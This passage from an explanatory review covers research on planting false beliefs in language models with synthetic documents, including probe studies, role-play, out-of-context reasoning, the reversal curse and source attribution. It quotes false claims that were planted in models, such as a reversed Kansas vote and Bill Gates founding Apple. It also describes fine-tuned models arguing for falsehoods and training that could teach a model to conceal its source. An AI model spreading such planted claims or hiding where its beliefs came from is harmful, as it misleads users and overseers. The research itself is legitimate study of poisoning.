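The first group of tests measured generality, meaning whether the model used the fact when a question did not mention it. The team gave models practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and asked about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for rough calculations that depended on the fact through several steps, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. Fine-tuned and prompted models both used most of the facts, while edited models mostly failed to. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, a model trained on the Fibonacci documents and a prompted model both recommended them and cited the invented researcher, in almost the same words.

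Fine-tuned and prompted models responded differently when challenged. One implanted fact was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52 percent to 48, when in fact they rejected it. The team told both models that their latest fine-tuning had taught them something false and that they should answer with what they actually believed. The fine-tuned model repeated that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model correctly answered that it had failed. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued with fine-tuned models for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The models kept most of their implanted facts and often tried to persuade Claude in return.

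Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in the planted facts either. The team told the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to question its own knowledge and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The model changed its position on the planted fact partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. This may reflect how developers train models to reason more than the strength of the belief, since that training probably gives models little practice in doubting settled facts.

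Belief in egregious facts was much less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it. Someone who tested the model only on physics problems would have concluded that it believed the law.

The third measure, internal representation, is based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take these numbers as input, to separate true statements from false ones about general knowledge. When applied to the implanted facts, the probes usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false. This happened with both fine-tuning and prompting, so the test can't be used to distinguish a belief that survives a challenge from one that doesn't.

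The team therefore built a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones. Each probe was trained on 59 facts and tested on the remaining one. The table shows the results for synthetic document fine-tuning. A "yes" in the table doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact, because the probe may be responding to a quirk of the training documents. For example, the invented documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

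The team included implanted true facts in the probes' training to stop the probes from simply detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents. When the team left them out, the probes caught more of the false events from before the cutoff. This suggests that, for at least some facts, the activations hold information about where the fact came from. It doesn't show that the model can use that information when asked about its training.

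### Whether the model is only playing along

A model could pass many of these tests by playing someone who believes the planted fact, without believing it itself. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise this problem for all research that depends on knowing what a model believes. In one example, a prompt casts Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent answering the President's questions about a security breach. The model assures the President that all is well and adds stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When told after prompts of this kind that it could stop role-playing, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

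By contrast, when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, so obedience to the system prompt does not fully explain the result. They think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about its identity. They also argue that the same doubts apply to facts implanted with synthetic documents. For example, a model trained on the cake documents might have learned to play a baker in a world with hotter ovens. In their view, a belief's stability across contexts probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it.

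Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that fine-tuned models are not just pretending to believe planted facts. They told a model without the fine-tuning to pretend that a false claim was true, and it did well on direct questions. When they also told it to examine its own reasoning, it abandoned the claim far more readily than a fine-tuned model did. They then put models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. For subtle falsehoods and false events dated before the model's training cutoff, the model told to pretend again abandoned the claim much more often.

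They also trained models to role-play. The training conversations stated that a set of facts was false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. Without that instruction, the trained models did not believe the facts. Similar conversations that never included the instruction did implant facts, so the conversational format was not the reason. The team suspects that training to pretend changed only the part of the model that handles role-play. Whatever the mechanism, training on synthetic documents has a different effect from training a model to pretend.

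This reply is good for plausible facts but weak for egregious ones. The model trained on the inverse cube law behaved much as if it were playing a part, which it dropped when asked for a critique. A strict probe also relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted facts a little like suppositions.

No test can rule out that a model is playing a role it never drops. But Smith and colleagues themselves hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts its behavior, and a role played in every situation would lead to the same predictions as a real belief. The remaining uncertainty is how the models would behave in untested situations.

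### Asking models which fact researchers implanted

Role-play is also a problem for models' reports about their training, because a model asked about its fine-tuning may offer a plausible guess. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned some false information in fine-tuning and asked them to identify it. One model said this was hard to pinpoint and offered two possibilities: drugs for the nerve disease ALS, such as Relyvrio, and the specifications of computer chips. One of the implanted facts was about Relyvrio, so half of the guess was right.

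Models trained only on the invented documents could name some of the implanted facts. They did so less often when the training also included ordinary web pages, and hardly ever when each document also began with the tag. These changes had little effect on how deeply the models believed the facts. The finished models therefore defended many implanted facts when challenged but could rarely name them as something they had recently learned, although a second model could sometimes elicit the answer over several turns.

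The models named the implanted fact about equally often whether the question described the new information as true or false. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the models were naming whatever subject came up most easily. The similar rates show that the models were not finding the fact by noticing that it was false. But a model that knew which documents it had been trained on would also give the same answer to both questions, so the similar rates don't rule out that the models knew this.

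Questions unrelated to training provide better evidence for their explanation. A model trained on the Relyvrio documents brought up Relyvrio and its invented trial results when asked how the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates drugs for rare nerve diseases. The web pages and the tag reduced both these mentions and the correct guesses. A model that mentions Relyvrio when asked about its training should get credit only if it does so more often than when asked, for example, to name any recent topic in medicine.

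### Rating training documents for realism

A model might also infer from the way a document reads that someone planted it. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B and the models fine-tuned from it to rate how realistic a sample of 40 training documents looked. For most of the implanted facts, the original model rated the documents as highly synthetic, often almost as unfavorably as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. Yet it took up the facts when the team trained it on these documents.

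This shows that a model can recognize machine-written text when asked and still learn from it. During training, the model isn't asked about the document and writes no assessment of it. The ratings don't show whether the model registers the artificial style during training with no effect on what it learns, or doesn't register it at all. Slocum and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

They also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. This weakened belief only in the egregious facts, even when a longer notice listed which claims were false. Models given the documents in their prompt easily recognized them as untrustworthy when asked. In another test, the team first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document fine-tuning, but this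 did not reduce its belief in the implanted facts.

If a model trained on documents with such a notice said that someone had inserted false documents into its training data, it would be right, but it might only be repeating a sentence it had seen 40,000 times. Researchers could check by training a second model on a version of the notice that gives a false account of where the documents came from. If that model repeated the false account, the first model's correct answer would be no evidence that it knew anything about its own training.

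After fine-tuning, the models rated documents about their own implanted fact as more realistic than the original model had. For some plausible facts, such as the Kansas vote and the drug approval, they even rated the invented documents as more realistic than a sample of real web pages.

It is tempting to read this as a sign that the models recognized their training documents, but a rating of realism is not a training report. A realistic document may never have been in the training data, and an obviously machine-written one may have been. The higher ratings have at least three possible explanations:

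- The model now believes the fact, so a document that states it no longer seems to contain an error.
- The style of the generated documents has become familiar.
- These particular documents have become familiar.

Only the last would be a trace of exposure to individual documents. Researchers could test for it by asking the fine-tuned model to rate documents about the same fact that were withheld from training. If their ratings rose just as much, familiarity with particular documents would not be needed to explain the result. Researchers could also ask the model to rate documents in the same style that stated the true fact, which would help separate the other two explanations. If the model had become used to the style, it should rate these higher too.

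The original model could correctly guess that somebody had planted these documents just because they looked machine-written, even though it had never trained on them. Fine-tuning makes this clue less useful for the documents the model has trained on. If a fine-tuned model relied on this clue to pick its own planted documents out of a mixed pile, it might choose invented documents about another subject instead.

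### Belief without exposure

Researchers can also produce something close to an implanted belief without planting documents about the fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, to treat any statement in a marked slot of its system prompt as something it already knew. They fine-tuned it on documents about roughly 1,000 false facts, placing each fact in the slot before its document, and added ordinary conversations to keep the model's other behavior stable. They then filled the slot with false facts that none of the training documents had covered.

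The belief rate counts only answers that use the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions in a separate series of runs, it rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. One new fact, which was in the prompt but not in any training document, was that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. Asked how old the company was, a model reasoned, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates".

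The model used most kinds of new fact nearly as often as models fine-tuned separately on each one when answering questions about consequences and rough calculations. It did worse with events after the knowledge cutoff, which it more often attributed to the prompt. In one set of conversations, it maintained the false fact through two rebuttals 47 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the original model, but the separately fine-tuned models did so more often.

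Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model was privately treating the facts as false. They found the ten words that its intermediate activations most strongly pointed to, and counted words such as "wrong" and "mistaken" among them. Just after a false fact in the slot, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one, almost no difference on this measure.

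One limit of this result is that, in some versions, the researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that did not mention the prompt, which, as they point out, could teach a model to hide its source without changing what it believes. Another is that a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90 percent of the new facts, but at most 20 percent of the time it did so without citing the prompt. Still, even if a model uses a fact confidently and says "I remember", that alone doesn't show that the fact was in its training data.

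A model can also come to believe a false fact without being fine-tuned on it. When Slocum and colleagues gave the original Llama a search result that supported a false fact, it often accepted the fact. It also favored the false versions of many events from after its knowledge cutoff. The team had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false versions, in which the events never happened, seemed more likely.

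Fine-tuning can also make a model accept as real things that none of the documents mentioned. Sutradhar and Roger tested 25 models, each fine-tuned on documents about one false fact. They asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8 percent, compared with 34 percent for the fine-tuned models. If researchers had planted a document about orrenite and counted each "real" as a sign that the model had learned from it, they would have overestimated the document's effect.

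Belief can still be useful evidence of exposure when researchers know how often the model would hold it anyway. Suppose a model asserts a claim 90 percent of the time after training on it and 50 percent of the time without. The assertion then multiplies the odds of exposure by only 1.8. If the rate without training is 1 percent, as it might be for the name of the lighthouse keeper at Tarn Skerry, the assertion multiplies the odds by 90. But an outside observer makes this inference by comparing models, which doesn't show that the model itself can make it.

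To test whether a model can report what it was trained on, researchers need to include facts that it believes but that weren't in its training documents. Sutradhar and Roger's method could supply them. Researchers could implant some invented facts with documents, put others in the prompt, and ask the model whether each fact was in its training documents. A model that answered "yes" equally often for both kinds would be reporting what it believed, regardless of where it got the belief.

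## Using planted information in situations the documents never showed

A model trained on the Tarn Skerry notice might answer "about 20 meters" when asked for the lighthouse's height in meters. The notice gives the height only as eleven fathoms, so the model has to combine the planted figure with the length of a fathom, which it learned in pretraining. This is out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses information from training that is absent from the prompt to reach an answer that no training text stated. If it answered "eleven fathoms", it would only be recalling the notice. Neither answer is a training report, which would have to mention the training data, as in "My training data included a notice about Tarn Skerry."

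The context is the prompt and anything the model has written so far. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably worked out the year internally. If it first writes that Swift was born in 1989, part of the reasoning is already in the context. Experimenters therefore usually forbid chain of thought, the intermediate steps written before the answer. Evans concedes that they often can't be sure whether a model is reasoning or repeating a memorized answer. Invented facts remove most of this doubt, because nobody has written the answers down.

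### Descriptions of invented chatbots

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Taken out of context*. They worried that a model undergoing a safety test might use what it had learned from published papers about the test, even if the prompt never mentioned those papers. To study a harmless version of this, they invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin replies in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly.

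The training documents described these habits but contained no examples of them. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked how it would answer a question such as "What's the weather like today?" Nothing in the prompt mentioned German, so to succeed as Pangolin, the model had to connect the name with the description and then write in German. The team asked 100 questions per chatbot and averaged the success rates over all seven.

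Their first attempt failed. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on 300 copies of each description, and it scored at most 6 percent, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning. They attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that no version contained a sample reply. After training on these paraphrases, GPT-3 scored 17 percent. The team also added three more chatbots with both descriptions and sample replies, so the model could learn that descriptions predict behavior. Without the paraphrases, these examples did not raise the score above the 2 percent baseline.

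*Taken out of context* does not establish why varied wording helps. One likely reason is that a model can predict 300 identical copies by memorizing one string of words, while 300 paraphrases mainly share the fact itself. Varied wording also seemed to help in *FictionalQA*.

Larger models did better than smaller ones in both families tested, GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions when asked new questions, but they were relatively worse at acting on them. Small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt, so part of this gap is not due to learning from documents. The habits were also easy to learn. GPT-3 could already write German, for example, so it only had to learn when to do so.

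A further experiment shows more directly that the descriptions caused the behavior. The team fine-tuned some copies of LLaMA-7B on all the descriptions and others on the same data without the Pangolin ones. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, to train both groups to write film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to 1 point and a reply in German earned 10. The prompt was in English and did not mention German, and nobody asked either group about its training. After 500 updates, the models that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88 percent of the time. The other models never earned the bonus and only learned to write more positive reviews.

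Berglund and colleagues also tested whether models could learn which sources to trust. They attributed each description to one of two invented outlets, TechNews or BusinessNews, which gave conflicting accounts of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unattributed description that matched one outlet's account. When these descriptions matched TechNews for 75 percent of the 40 chatbots, the model gave TechNews's version for 92 percent of the remaining 20. The model had evidently learned something about the sources, but the outlets' names were part of the text, and the researchers tested the model only on the chatbots' habits. The experiment therefore didn't show whether the model could identify which outlet had reported a given habit.

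### When the order of words hides a fact

A model's ability to use a planted fact may depend on which half of the fact the question gives. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", in which the description always came before the name. The model produced the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, as in "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", but the right description 0.1 percent of the time when given the name.

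These figures are averages over 30 invented celebrities, each with 30 paraphrased sentences. Strict grading explains little of the gap. In a second set of facts, where the name came first in training, the model gave the exact description 50 percent of the time when given the name, but never gave the right name when given the description. It assigned the right name no higher probability than it assigned a random name from the training data.

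The team tried other models and settings, a much larger dataset, and extra celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, but none of this removed the effect. Paraphrases, which had made the Pangolin experiment succeed, did not help either, because they all kept the original order. Models easily reversed the fact when it was in the prompt, so they can follow the logic, and the problem is in retrieving what they learned in training.

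The effect seems to extend to real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity only 33 percent when given the parent. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

The team pointed out that a model might have inferred the reverse of a fact without saying so when prompted. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence for something like this by asking the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. They fine-tuned six chat models on the same invented celebrities. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. Open answers are scored by how many words of the correct answer they contain, and guessing would get 25 percent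 of the multiple-choice questions right.

| Order in training | What the question gives | Open answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The model in the second row almost never produces the name when asked an open question, but it usually picks the name from a list of four. All six models behaved this way, with multiple-choice scores between about 65 and 78 percent. A researcher who asked only open questions would have concluded that the models had not learned the connection.

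In the last row, by contrast, the model could name Hawthorne when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it did little better than chance when his name was one of four options. Lin and colleagues asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, and the models nearly always began with a name. In one case, a model began with Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, stated that he had composed the symphony, and chose him. The team concluded that models tend to start from names when they retrieve facts about people, and that this fails if training only taught them to recall the name from the description.

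The reversal curse also depends on how a model was trained. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, whose pretraining includes filling gaps in a text, scored about 80 percent on a reversed task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Researchers who plant documents in an ordinary chat model should still expect the curse.

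Training reports could be affected in the same way. Suppose researchers plant the sentence about Hawthorne and then ask the model whether its training data included anything about Uriah Hawthorne. If the model says "no", it may only have failed to recall the fact from his name, and it might say "yes" if asked about the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". Showing the model the whole document avoids this problem because the document includes both the name and the description, while an open question such as "What were you trained on?" includes neither. Researchers can reduce the problem by planting each fact in both orders, or by asking about the name and the description in separate questions and reporting the results separately.

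### Inferring a city from distances

Unlike the chatbot descriptions, the training documents in *Connecting the Dots* never stated the fact that the model later used. The team replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and compass direction between these places and known cities. One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

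That distance puts the unknown city somewhere on a large circle around Sydney, and London fits about as well as Paris. The distance from a second known city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance is usually enough to tell which point is correct. The team made this harder by adding random errors to the distances. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no example revealed the answer by naming a nearby city. The model trained on 5,045 examples for each of the five places, with every example in a separate document.

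After training, the model predicted distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. The team then asked it which city a label stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning allowed. Ten fine-tuned models named the correct city 56 percent of the time on average. The model could also use the city's identity to answer a question about its food. When asked to choose a typical food of the place from a list that included dishes from neighboring countries, it gave the correct one an average probability of 57 percent.

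The team suspects that the model settled on a location during fine-tuning. They think it unlikely that the model memorized thousands of distances and worked out the city only when asked, because GPT-3.5 did much worse when given distances in the prompt. Settling on a location early would also make sense because a single link between City 50337 and Paris, together with the geography the model already knew, would improve its predictions on all 5,045 examples. Later work has suggested that fine-tuning sometimes produces such effects by adding roughly the same vector to the model's internal activations every time.

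Four other tasks tested different kinds of hidden information:

- **Coins.** The model trained on the results of single flips of biased coins, written as short Python programs. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that does so 80 percent of the time, with 90 percent confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers were often wrong, but their probabilities correctly separated 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5.
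- **Functions.** The model trained on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name. It could then write Python definitions for most of the simplest ones, such as adding 14, but had trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition.
- **Mixture of functions.** Each training document showed three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions. The model did poorly when asked to pick out the pair from a list, though better than the baseline.
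- **Parity learning.** The model trained on whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even. It gave the correct value of each hidden variable an average probability of 80 percent.

The functions task is also an exception to the reversal curse. Models trained to predict the output from the input could sometimes recover the input from the output. The team suggests this worked because the model already knew how to invert simple functions but had no general rule linking "Uriah Hawthorne" to "Abyssal Melodies".

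To compare fine-tuning with prompting, the team put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the parity problem. The comparison favors fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models trained on thousands of examples for each question, the prompted model was not allowed to reason in writing, and the team made no special effort to improve the prompts. But increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 hardly helped, so having too few examples was probably not the main problem. GPT-4 did better with prompts in preliminary tests, and after fine-tuning it also did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them.

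The experiments from 2023 and 2024 show that out-of-context reasoning was possible in models of that period, though the team describes even the successes as unreliable and sensitive to the wording of prompts. All of these models are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. Other researchers have since found much broader effects of narrow training. For example, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues taught a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it were living in the 19th century.

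### Combining two planted facts

Answering a question about food in City 50337 takes two steps. The model must connect the label to Paris or France, a link it learned in fine-tuning, and then recall a dish from there, which it learned in pretraining. The task is harder when both steps depend on planted facts. Berglund and colleagues tested this by describing Pangolin in some documents and stating in others that a company called Latent had made it. They then asked how Latent's AI would reply. The best model scored only 9 percent across the seven chatbots, although GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one version of the prompt.

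Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran a larger and more controlled test. They invented 693 pairs of facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question that required both facts, along with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs, with questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

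All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, could answer questions about the individual facts, and most of the combined questions if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The team could also check probabilities for the two open models, and the correct city was no more likely than an answer taken from a different question.

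The order in which the model looks up facts could explain such a failure. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so it must find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up her birthplace. If training stored facts in random layers, however, about half the pairs would be in a usable order, and accuracy would be around 50 percent. The team also forced the order in Llama 3 by training one group of layers on the marriages and a later group on the birthplaces, but this did not help.

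The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when one fact was planted and the other was natural. For example, after training on the statement that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite programming language. This pattern fits the results on City 50337 but is harder to reconcile with GPT-3's German replies as Latent's AI. However, those replies came from one task and one prompt, and replying in German may have been an especially easy habit to trigger.

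More recent models are better at combining natural facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asked models questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of these two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step ones correctly, compared with 31 and 7 percent for Claude Opus 4. The models knew the facts from pretraining, so these scores don't show whether newer models can combine facts that researchers planted separately.

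A model's failure to combine planted facts is weak evidence that it didn't learn them. If it can't say where Russ's spouse was born, researchers should ask separately who the spouse is and where that person was born.

### Recognizing a described chatbot from its replies

In the Pangolin test, the prompt gave the name and the model had to produce the behavior. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the reverse in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, asking whether a model that saw German replies would infer that they came from Pangolin. This is abduction, which means inferring the explanation that best fits an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained.

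They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. Two were Pangolin and a version of Albatross that gives only wrong "yes" or "no" answers. The third, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. As before, the training data described the chatbots' habits without showing them. They then gave the models a conversation in which the assistant's earlier replies followed one of these habits, and asked, in various wordings, "What is your name and how do you behave?"

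After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time and Axolotl less than 1 percent. It had called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time without seeing any replies, so the German replies multiplied the odds by at least 5.5. The same test failed for the other two chatbots. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl less often after seeing replies full of words that began with vowels, and GPT-4o mini didn't reliably identify any of the three. Models without the fine-tuning never gave the invented names, as expected.

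In the second experiment, the observations also came from training. The team trained two GPT-4o models, one already fine-tuned on the descriptions and one not, in seven rounds of 50 replies each. The share of words beginning with a vowel in the training replies rose from 30 to 40 percent in the first round to more than 90 percent in the last. None of these replies mentioned Axolotl. The model fine-tuned on the descriptions reached an average of 50 percent vowel-initial words after four rounds, while the other model needed all seven.

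After each round, the team asked the model for its name without showing it any examples. In rounds one to five, it called itself Axolotl more often than it had before the first round, with the highest rate at about round two. By round six, the rate had fallen below its starting level, even though the model's replies were more like Axolotl's than ever. How closely the model followed the described habit was therefore a poor guide to whether it would give the chatbot's name. The team suggests that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions as it trained on new data.

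A model could pass these tests without a chain of reasoning. *Cross-context abduction*, an earlier write-up that presents the experiments as preliminary, suggests that training may simply have moved the model's representation of "Pangolin" closer to its representation of German. German text would then elicit the name. Some training questions also asked which chatbot to use for German replies, and the answer was Pangolin. The model had therefore practiced getting from the word "German" to the name, so the reversal curse did not prevent it from making that link. Only the step from actual German sentences to that association was new.

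Imran and colleagues propose questions that could separate the two explanations, such as which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the model is named after an amphibian. An association with Pangolin would not be enough to answer either question. Both explanations depend on the planted descriptions, so which one is right matters little for showing that the descriptions had a lasting effect.

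### Knowing the answer without knowing where it came from

Untrained models rarely reply in German as Pangolin or identify City 50337 as Paris, so a model that does either must have retained something from its training and can use it in a new kind of task. But as with the false oven temperature for cakes, it can do this without having learned that the information came from training documents.

Before seeing any German replies, GPT-4o said about half the time that its name was Pangolin. An accurate report of its training would have been that the data described a chatbot called Pangolin. The model instead applied those descriptions to itself. An outside observer could infer from its answers that descriptions of Pangolin were probably in the training data.

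A capable model that was allowed to reason in writing might well make the inference too. If asked about its training, it could reason that no atlas lists a City 50337, yet it knows where the place is, so someone must have trained it on data about the city. Its report would be true, but the model would have inferred it from how strange the fact was. The same reasoning would not work for an ordinary fact, such as the year a real museum opened, because the model could have learned that from many documents.

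Even a correct inference about the subject would not show what the documents contained. The model worked out from distances that City 50337 is Paris, so it should answer "no" if asked whether its training data included the sentence "City 50337 is Paris". A model that answers "yes" whenever a statement agrees with what it has learned would report falsely here, and better out-of-context reasoning would lead it to make more such errors.

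A version of the city experiment could test for this. Researchers would include City 50337's distance to Sydney in the training data but leave out its distance to Lima. A model that had inferred the city's location could estimate both distances, which would make the two statements equally plausible. The researchers would then ask the model whether each statement had been in its training data. They would repeat the test with many pairs of cities, choosing at random which distance in each pair to withhold. If the model answered "yes" equally often for the planted and withheld distances, it would have learned where the city is but could not report which distances it was trained on.

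## Naming the documents and saying how many there were

A model that has worked out where City 50337 is can estimate its distance from Lima even if no training document included that distance. Naming the document a fact came from depends more directly on the documents, as does listing everything they contained on a subject without omitting or inventing anything.

### Recalling every diary entry

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested the listing task with invented diaries. They gave each diarist a random number of entries, from one to eight. Each entry was a separate training document, with a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1" and one to eight short lines such as "Time: Morning". After fine-tuning a model on the entries, they instructed it to "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order."

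An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no errors. If Tom wrote four entries, a model that gives three has left out part of its training data, and a model that gives five has made a false report. Both answers score zero, as does one with four entries and a single wrong line. The team therefore also compared the number of entries in each answer with the true number, and separately checked the entries for errors.

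The team also trained the models on the task itself, using the instruction and the complete answer for 90 percent of the diarists. For the remaining 10 percent, the models trained on each entry separately but never on the full list. The team tested the models on half of these diarists and used the other half to decide when to stop training. When the team first tried training on the diaries and then on the task, the models forgot the diaries, so the team combined the two.

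They tested three families of small models, OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5, with between 7 million and about 3 billion weights, on datasets of 1,000 to 64,000 diarists. Larger models generally did better. Training on more diarists also helped, if the model was large enough to memorize them. With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million weights answered 92 percent of the test questions perfectly, while the smallest Flan-T5 answered only 13 percent perfectly. Flan-T5 models began to improve only at 783 million weights, and only on the two largest datasets.

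That 13 percent is about what a model would score by stopping at random. The test set had equal numbers of diarists with one entry, two entries and so on up to eight, so a model that reproduced every entry perfectly but stopped at a random point would be right one time in eight, or 12.5 percent. The team found that the less successful models did give a seemingly random number of entries.

They then trained other models on the same diaries with each diarist's entries merged into one document. Every model did much better, and all the Flan-T5 models were almost perfect. The models could evidently memorize the material, so their difficulty was gathering it from separate documents. One likely reason is that a merged document ends after Tom's last entry, so a model that memorizes the document also memorizes where to stop. When the entries are separate documents, they all end the same way, and nothing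 in Tom's fourth entry marks it as his last. The gap between the two versions narrowed for most OPT models as the number of diarists grew, but hardly at all for most Flan-T5 models.

Stopping at the right number is better evidence of the extent of a model's knowledge than a single correct answer is. A model asked for Tom's second entry would give the same correct answer whether Tom had written two entries or eight. To stop after his fourth, it has to treat Tom differently from a diarist who wrote five. A fixed rule, such as always stopping after four, would succeed at most one time in eight, and the diarists' names don't indicate how many entries they wrote. The OPT model's 92 percent success rate therefore means its stopping point depended on how many entries each diarist had in the training data.

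The experiment doesn't show how the model does this. During training, it may have linked Tom's name to the number four, which the numbered headings would make easier. Or it may recall the entries in order and stop after the fourth because it retained nothing under "Tom's Diary Entry 5". Real documents about a subject are rarely numbered, so a model that relied on the headings would have trouble counting them. Accuracy did not fall as the number of entries rose, but no diarist had more than eight. Every diarist had at least one entry, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would invent a diary for someone who never appeared in its training data.

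The correct answer is also the same for both versions, although the model trained on one document about Tom in the merged version and four in the separate version. If the question had been "How many documents about Tom were in your training data?", the correct answers would have been one and four. Prato and colleagues measured how much a model knew about a diarist. This matched the number of documents only because they put each entry in its own document.

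### Giving each document an identifier

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wrote an identifier into each training document so that a model could name its source. They generated 100,000 documents about invented people, each combining facts about two to four of them, and made sure that every fact appeared in only one document. The identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, with the surnames in random order. A document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

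The team first continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents with their identifiers. To teach the model to cite, they then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the correct identifier. For example, the model should answer a question about where Lora Johnston works with "Microsoft Teams", followed by "bro-goo-aus-joh". The team tested the model on questions about the other half of the documents, which the fine-tuning had not covered.

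The model rarely cited the right document when the identifier appeared only at the document's beginning or end. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a model trained with the identifier at the end learns to produce it after the whole document, whereas a question about Lora Johnston supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8 percent of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was also right for 47.3 percent of those correct answers. It therefore gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42 percent of the questions.

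Repetition added about 80 percent more text to the training data and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Another method needed less computation. It left the identifier at the end of the document and taught the model to give its answer, then write out the rest of the document until it reached the identifier. This also produced reasonable citations, and it harmed the model's prediction of ordinary English less.

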